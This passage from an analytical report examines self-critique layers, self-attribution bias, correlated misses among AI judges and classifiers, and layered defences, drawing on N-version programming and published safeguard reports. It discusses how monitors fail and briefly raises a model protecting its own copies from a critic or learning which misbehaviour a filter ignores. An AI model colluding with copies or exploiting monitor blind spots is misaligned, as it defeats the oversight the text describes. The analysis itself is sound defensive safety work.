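Zhang and colleagues report that Claude agreed with the stronger classifier 78% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many of the cases Claude missed it would have caught in a fresh context. To measure that, researchers would need to have Claude judge the same conversations with and without a fresh context, then compare both sets of judgments with the stronger classifier's labels.

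There are reasons to expect a smaller loss than in the coding experiments. Much of self-assessment is about what the user is trying to do, and a model may be more willing to call a user's request harmful than its own action. Claude's training for the task would also directly counter the bias if the example conversations included Claude's own harmful answers. But self-assessment also records Claude's unauthorised actions in agent applications, which closely resemble the actions that models underrated in the experiments.

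The 78% also doesn't measure how often self-assessment misses harmful help that Claude gave, because it can include conversations in which Claude refused a harmful request. Those should be easy to flag, since Claude has already recognised the problem. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, and Claude refused in 700 of them. If self-assessment flags 90% of those 700, it needs to flag only 150 of the other 300 to reach 78% overall. It would then miss half of the conversations in which Claude gave harmful help. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic can calculate the real figure because Claude reports in each assessment whether it refused.

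A follow-up verdict may still be the right choice for a monitor that reads everything. It takes much less compute than a fresh review of the whole exchange, and a biased monitor that covers all traffic can catch more misuse than an unbiased one that a deployer can run on only a tenth of it. The case for a fresh review is stronger when the critic approves an agent's actions, because one wrongly approved action may do irreversible damage. Actions that risky are also a small part of most sessions, so a deployer can more easily review each one afresh.

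A deployer can run a follow-up on every conversation and a fresh review on a random 2%. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token conversation, this would add about 2.4% to the cost and show how much the follow-up misses. The sample has to be random because reviewing only conversations with borderline follow-up ratings would miss the worst cases, such as a leak that the model rates 10 in a fresh context but 0 in a follow-up.

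### How well the remedies work

Moving the material to a new conversation is the most direct remedy for self-attribution bias, and Khullar and colleagues recommend it. The wrapper can copy the whole transcript into the new conversation as material to inspect, so the critic doesn't have to lose any information.

The benefit may be small when the mistakes aren't the model's own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then had the same model review them. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors found.

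| Review | F1 | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, finished work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single follow-up could easily be due to chance. Song originally reported a clear advantage over the single follow-up too, but it was no longer clear after he excluded a run whose records he couldn't verify. The records of the other runs are also unverified.

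This small study doesn't refute the larger one, because its errors were planted. The model didn't choose them, so the findings of Khullar and colleagues would predict little bias. Song's more useful result is that every kind of review, including review in a fresh context, missed more than 70% of the errors. GPT-5 got its near-perfect score in a fresh context on a task where it only had to rate whole patches, which is much easier than finding an unknown number of errors in a document.

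A critic from another developer avoids the bias of a model reviewing its own reply, and may have knowledge that the base model lacks. But different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so two of the best models may differ less in their errors than a deployer expects.

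That 60% isn't the chance that a second model will miss a harmful answer, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to the problem by studying models that act as judges. The errors of their ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same information as n judges with an average correlation ρ:

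n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten verdicts therefore gave about as much information as three and a half independent ones. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to about 1.65 independent judges, so adding one different critic still helps meaningfully.

A critic built on a different type of model can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built to make decisions, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with high reasoning effort. This is a reason for caution about replacing self-critique with separate classifiers, although the test did not involve safety. Shared errors may come from the written criteria as well as the models, and a classifier trained on a vague rule can have the same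 problem.

**Calibration on the model's own outputs.** The test on saved answers described earlier can also measure the conditional miss rate, as long as people label the harmful answers and the critic reads them in the same format it will use in deployment. If the critic misses 20 out of 100 harmful answers, the true rate is probably between about 13% and 29%, assuming the 100 answers are independent. Comparing a follow-up with a fresh review on those answers would also show how many more of them the critic misses in the cheaper format.

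In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues also recommend testing each pair of model and judge against known answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that several judges share. Either way, the deployer has to repeat the test after changing the base model, because the new model will fail on different requests.

Deployers can use calibration to detect that the critic is too lenient and to choose a better threshold. But calibration can't restore the separation between good and bad answers that is lost in a follow-up review, so catching more harmful answers in that format means flagging more harmless ones.

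### What a fresh context leaves in place

Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The results were far more encouraging for planted mistakes, which the models often had the knowledge to correct. Tsui acknowledges that some of the remaining errors may reflect poor attention rather than missing knowledge, but presenting them as someone else's didn't solve the problem in either case. The tests covered mathematics and factual claims, so the rate for safety mistakes could be quite different.

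The clearest remaining blind spot is knowledge the model lacks. In the cleaning products case, searching a reliable reference would help much more than asking the model again, because the search adds information that neither call had.

Self-critique also leaves in place a mistaken idea of what counts as harm. If training has taught a model that financial advice is acceptable whenever it includes a disclaimer, the base model will write such advice and the critic will approve it. Clearer instructions may correct this, but only after the deployer has noticed the pattern. The inherited blind spots that 凤凰网 lists for self-assessment also come from training, so moving the assessment to a new conversation wouldn't remove them.

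Other failures happen because the transcript lacks facts the critic needs. For example, a critic reading an email that sends a contract to an outside lawyer may be unable to tell whether the company has hired that lawyer. If the answer itself disguises its meaning, such as with figurative language, the disguise also remains when the answer is copied into the new conversation.

A critic with a fresh context might also fail if a future model deliberately protects its own copies, because the model could recognise its own style without being told who wrote the text. Khullar and colleagues don't think deliberate protection explains their results, and current models' ratings barely changed when the prompt named them as the author. A deployer worried about this risk would need a critic that is not another copy of the base model.

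## How much credit a self-critique layer earns in a layered defence

Fourth, the three views disagree about how much safer self-critique makes a system that has other safeguards. In a layered defence, harm occurs only if every safeguard fails, so the benefit of self-critique depends on how many of the harmful answers missed by the other layers it catches. A critic that catches 90% of harmful answers in general should cut what gets past the other layers to a tenth only if it is just as good at catching the answers those layers miss.

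### Multiplying failure rates

The usual argument for layers is that, if they fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this rule and objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a set of safety techniques assumed to fail independently reduces the probability of failure to one in ten billion.

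Two layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. For a base model and its critic, the following formula holds with or without independence:

P(harm gets through) = P(model fails) × P(critic misses | model fails)

The last term is the conditional miss rate. The multiplication argument replaces it with the critic's ordinary miss rate, which gives the right answer only if the two rates are equal.

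When two layers examine the same input, the formula can also use the correlation between their misses, ρ. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give it in this form, where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' overall miss rates:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0 and 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second layer then misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first, even though it misses only 10% of all attacks.

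Layers can be correlated without having anything in common except the attacks they face. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to recognise, and each layer misses 3% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 73% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if pure chance decides which attacks each layer misses within each group, both layers miss

0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73² ≈ 5.4%

A critic with different weights, from a different company, can still add much less protection than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest if it has trouble catching the same attacks as the other layers.

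### A better score, a worse layer

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the base model gives a harmful answer to 100 of them. The deployer can add either a self-critic or a separate classifier. On a standard test of harmful texts, the self-critic misses 5% and the classifier misses 20%. On the base model's 100 harmful answers, the self-critic misses 60 and the classifier misses 25.

| | Self-critic | Separate classifier |
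|---|---|---|
| Misses on the standard test | 5% | 20% |
| Misses after the base model has failed | 60% | 25% |
| Expected attack success, using the test scores | 0.5% | 2% |
| Actual attack success | 6% | 2.5% |

On the test, the self-critic looks four times as good as the classifier, yet it lets through more than twice as much harm. Its two miss rates can both be true because the base model's own failures are harder to recognise than most of the harmful texts in a standard test. The 5% can't be the self-critic's average miss rate over these 1,000 attacks, because its 60 misses alone are 6% of them.

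The numbers are invented, but a conditional miss rate of 60% is not far-fetched, since the rate for self-evaluation on Llama was about 52%.

A deployer doesn't have to choose, and could put the self-critic behind the classifier. The formula then gains a third term:

P(harm gets through) = P(model fails) × P(classifier misses | model fails) × P(critic misses | both fail)

The classifier leaves 25 harmful answers for the critic. Knowing that the critic misses 60 of the original 100 doesn't tell the deployer how many of these 25 it will miss:

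| How the misses overlap | Harmful answers left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The critic catches everything the classifier missed | 0 | 0% |
| The critic's misses are unrelated to the classifier's | 15 | 1.5% |
| The critic misses everything the classifier missed | 25 | 2.5% |

All three outcomes are possible with the same two layers and the same individual miss rates. To find out which is closest, the deployer has to run the critic on the answers that got past both the base model and the classifier. Ordinary logs may not show this, since a system that stops at the first block never runs the later checks. In a test, the deployer should therefore run every layer on every saved answer.

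The sample also shrinks quickly. If 1,000 attacks leave only 25 answers for the critic to check and it catches 10, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

How useful the critic looks depends on the order in which the deployer counts the layers. The critic removes 40 of the 100 harmful answers if it is counted before the classifier, but only 10 in the middle case above if it is counted after. The two layers together remove the same number either way. A deployer who already has the classifier and is deciding whether to add the critic should use the 10, and weigh it against the harmless answers that the critic would block and the classifier would have let through.

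### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers argued about the same assumption forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote on their outputs. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that ordinary programs could be combined into an extremely reliable system.

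Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the versions failed independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs meant to represent realistic use.

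Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But the programs failed on the same inputs so often that the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some of these shared failures came from different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the programs, that affected the same difficult inputs. One programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, but their program's failures were still correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

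The figures also show that a correlated layer can still help a great deal. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single version, which is about 17 times better. If failures had been independent, a majority of the three would have failed on only about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 inputs in a million, so the actual failure rate was more than 25 times what independence predicts.

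The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the experiment hadn't followed the proper method. They objected to the lack of a required development process, the small acceptance test and the short specification, which they thought left little room for diversity. They also pointed to their own later study, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions and found only one identical pair.

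Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study hadn't reported the analysis needed to compare it with theirs. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification restricted diversity by telling programmers which algorithms to use. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of those critics. The team used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

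Knight and Leveson had much the stronger case on independence, but they had tested one small application and never concluded that extra versions were useless. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly concluded that diverse versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but that independence is not a tenable assumption and the actual dependence is hard to measure. The question has become practical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions easy to write.

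The program versions in the 1986 experiment had a better chance of failing independently than a model and its self-critic do, because different people wrote them, some of them 3,000 miles apart, while a self-critic has the same weights as the model it checks. The comparison isn't exact, since a majority vote can fail when two of three versions fail, while a layered defence fails only when every layer does.

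### The same test on AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, repeated this kind of test on safeguards for AI agents. The layers judged 1,119 proposed actions, such as deleting a database, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models.

| Pair of layers | Each misses | Both should miss, if independent | Both missed |
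|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models closely match the hypothetical pair with a correlation of 0.5, since each missed about half of what the other missed.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection:

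n = ln P(all layers miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two independent layers score 2, and two equally accurate layers that always miss the same actions score 1. When only firm blocks counted as catches, pairs of language models scored 1.22 to 1.44, while the rules paired with one language model scored 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, as an OpenAI model paired with one from DeepSeek scored 1.26.

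A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the defence. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the language models had already caught nearly all of the newly blocked actions, and the extra rules stopped nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Improving a self-critic's benchmark score may likewise do little to strengthen a layered defence.

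Yang also found that a layer's value can depend on what counts as a catch. Adding a fourth judge to one group of three seemed to stop 21 more actions, but in 8 of those cases the judge had only asked for human review, and the experiment had no human reviewers. A self-critic that flags conversations earns credit only if someone acts on the flags in time.

Fixed rules are still not a good replacement for a critic. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services and similar infrastructure. An attacker who knew the rules could also evade them, which nobody in this experiment was trying to do. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were clearly less independent. In the main test, Yang detected no correlation between the two but couldn't establish that they were independent.

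Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B against attackers who adapted to the defence. The safeguards included a separately trained classifier, two probes and a filter for improbable text. None of them was a self-critic, and the model dates from 2023, but the study shows what can go wrong when a deployer tests layers separately and combines the scores.

The researchers first attacked each safeguard alone and counted the harmful requests that got past all of them, then attacked the assembled system. Based on the separate tests, the six layers other than the classifier should have let through 47% of requests when combined, but they let through 57%. The best single layer let through 65%, so combining the layers gave less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger layer alone.

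Chance explains much of the gap. An attack on the undefended model succeeded on about 74% of requests, but not always the same ones, and the correlation between two runs was 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests. Treating the runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore show a seven-point benefit from combining them, even though neither run had a safeguard. The predicted rate for two of the four pairs was also 67%.

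The same randomness makes a high correlation hard to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between most safeguards, no higher than they would expect from repeating the attack with no defence. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. But the cause of the correlation makes little difference to a deployer estimating how much harm gets through.

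The classifier provided nearly all of the protection. Alone, it let through 3% of requests, compared with 2% for the full set of seven layers. Under a different method of attack, the classifier let through 19%. The credit a layer earns therefore depends on the attack as well as the system.

The extra layers made the system nearly unusable for some harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. The seven-layer system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts in a second harmless set.

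### What developers and evaluators publish

Anthropic avoids the multiplication in its published arguments. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's case for models that might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company's policy requires several layers, each meant to catch what the earlier ones miss. The main layers are the base model's safety training and classifiers that check requests and answers. Offline monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and paid threat intelligence are meant to detect attacks that get past both.

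Anthropic argues that nobody can quantify this risk with confidence, so instead of assigning each layer a failure rate, it aims to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Much of its evidence comes from attacks on a model protected by classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on a first question, only four got answers to all eight questions, which took them about 50 hours on average.

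This is the right kind of test because its result reflects any tendency of the layers to fail together. Its main weakness is that the classifiers participants attacked were earlier and larger than the ones Anthropic deployed. It also doesn't show how much each layer contributed, so another deployer can't use it to estimate what self-critique would add.

One part of the argument resembles an informal multiplication of probabilities. Anthropic considers an attacker who buys a secret jailbreak on the black market. The seller would need to find it well before anyone else and sell it only to people who kept it quiet, and the buyer would have to risk detection. Anthropic judges this combination unlikely. That may be right, but the conditions aren't independent, because a seller careful enough to keep a jailbreak from Anthropic would probably also be good at hiding the sale.

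Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, more formally than chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post on the report. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic breaks each misalignment risk into three factors: the probability that the problem occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

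Multiplying the factors doesn't require them to be independent, provided the last one is estimated for cases where the problem has already occurred. Anthropic seems to reason this way. It considers harm "likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is widespread and unnoticed. It also acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if models were good at acting covertly.

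Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous, because if misalignment is widespread and nobody has noticed it, the checks meant to find it have already failed. The same objection applies to a self-critic. He also doubts that anyone can measure the three factors, so the estimate may be unreliable even if the formula is correct.

The report contains some measurements of layers working together. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor its staff's use of Claude, and a second stage filters out false alarms. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Mowshowitz considers this acceptable if the losses are random. If they follow a pattern, a model could learn which kinds of misbehaviour the second stage ignores.

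Outside the risk reports, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with a classifier, but their results are evidence only about that pair, not about a critic that gives a written verdict.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) surveys filtering of training data, later safety training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release, with the evidence and limitations for each. Some of these safeguards should fail for quite different reasons. For instance, a stolen password defeats access control but doesn't make a harmful answer harder for a critic to recognise. But evidence about each safeguard separately can't show how much two of them achieve together.

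*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives guidance on producing that evidence. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessment and then decide whether the whole case is sufficient. It also recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence. It allows tests that attack either all the safeguards combined or individual components, which is reasonable for general guidance. But component tests aren't enough to support a claim about a layered defence, as the results from Alotaibi and Ahmed show.

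### Whether a correlated layer is still worth having

A correlated layer can still help. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces attack success whenever it blocks anything the first one lets through. In the invented example, the self-critic cuts attack success from 10% to 6% by itself, and might cut it from 2.5% to 1.5% when placed behind the classifier. If the self-critic costs little to run and blocks few harmless answers, most deployers would want that improvement.

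Adding a self-critic can make a system less safe if it leads the deployer to relax another safeguard. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the base model, and a classifier misses 25% of those successes. The classifier has been annoying customers, and the deployer believes that the self-critic misses only 5% of harmful answers, so they raise the classifier's threshold until it misses 50%. They expect attack success of 10% × 50% × 5% = 0.25%. If the critic actually misses 60%, the result is 10% × 50% × 60% = 3%, which is worse than the 2.5% they would get from the stricter classifier with no critic.

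In this example, the extra layer no longer helps once the classifier's miss rate rises above about 42%. A deployer might also use the supposed extra protection to justify releasing a more capable model or employing fewer human reviewers. The effects of these decisions are harder to quantify, but they could easily matter more than the critic's direct effect.

A layer can also give false assurance when it isn't running. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, says the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and has since revised its rating of the risk. However well the classifiers had done in tests,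 they missed everything they should have caught in that traffic.

A self-critique wrapper that relies on a provider's model has a similar weakness, because the provider may change the model. When Yang requested one Claude model as a judge, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had replied. A deployer should log that field and regularly send the live system answers known to be harmful, to check that the critic still runs and rejects them.

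Until a deployer has measured how many harmful answers the critic catches that the other layers miss, the safest assumption for setting thresholds is that it catches none. The critic can still run in the meantime, since anything it catches will reduce harm without giving the deployer a reason to weaken another safeguard. The deployer can then use its verdicts on answers that got past the classifier to make the measurement.
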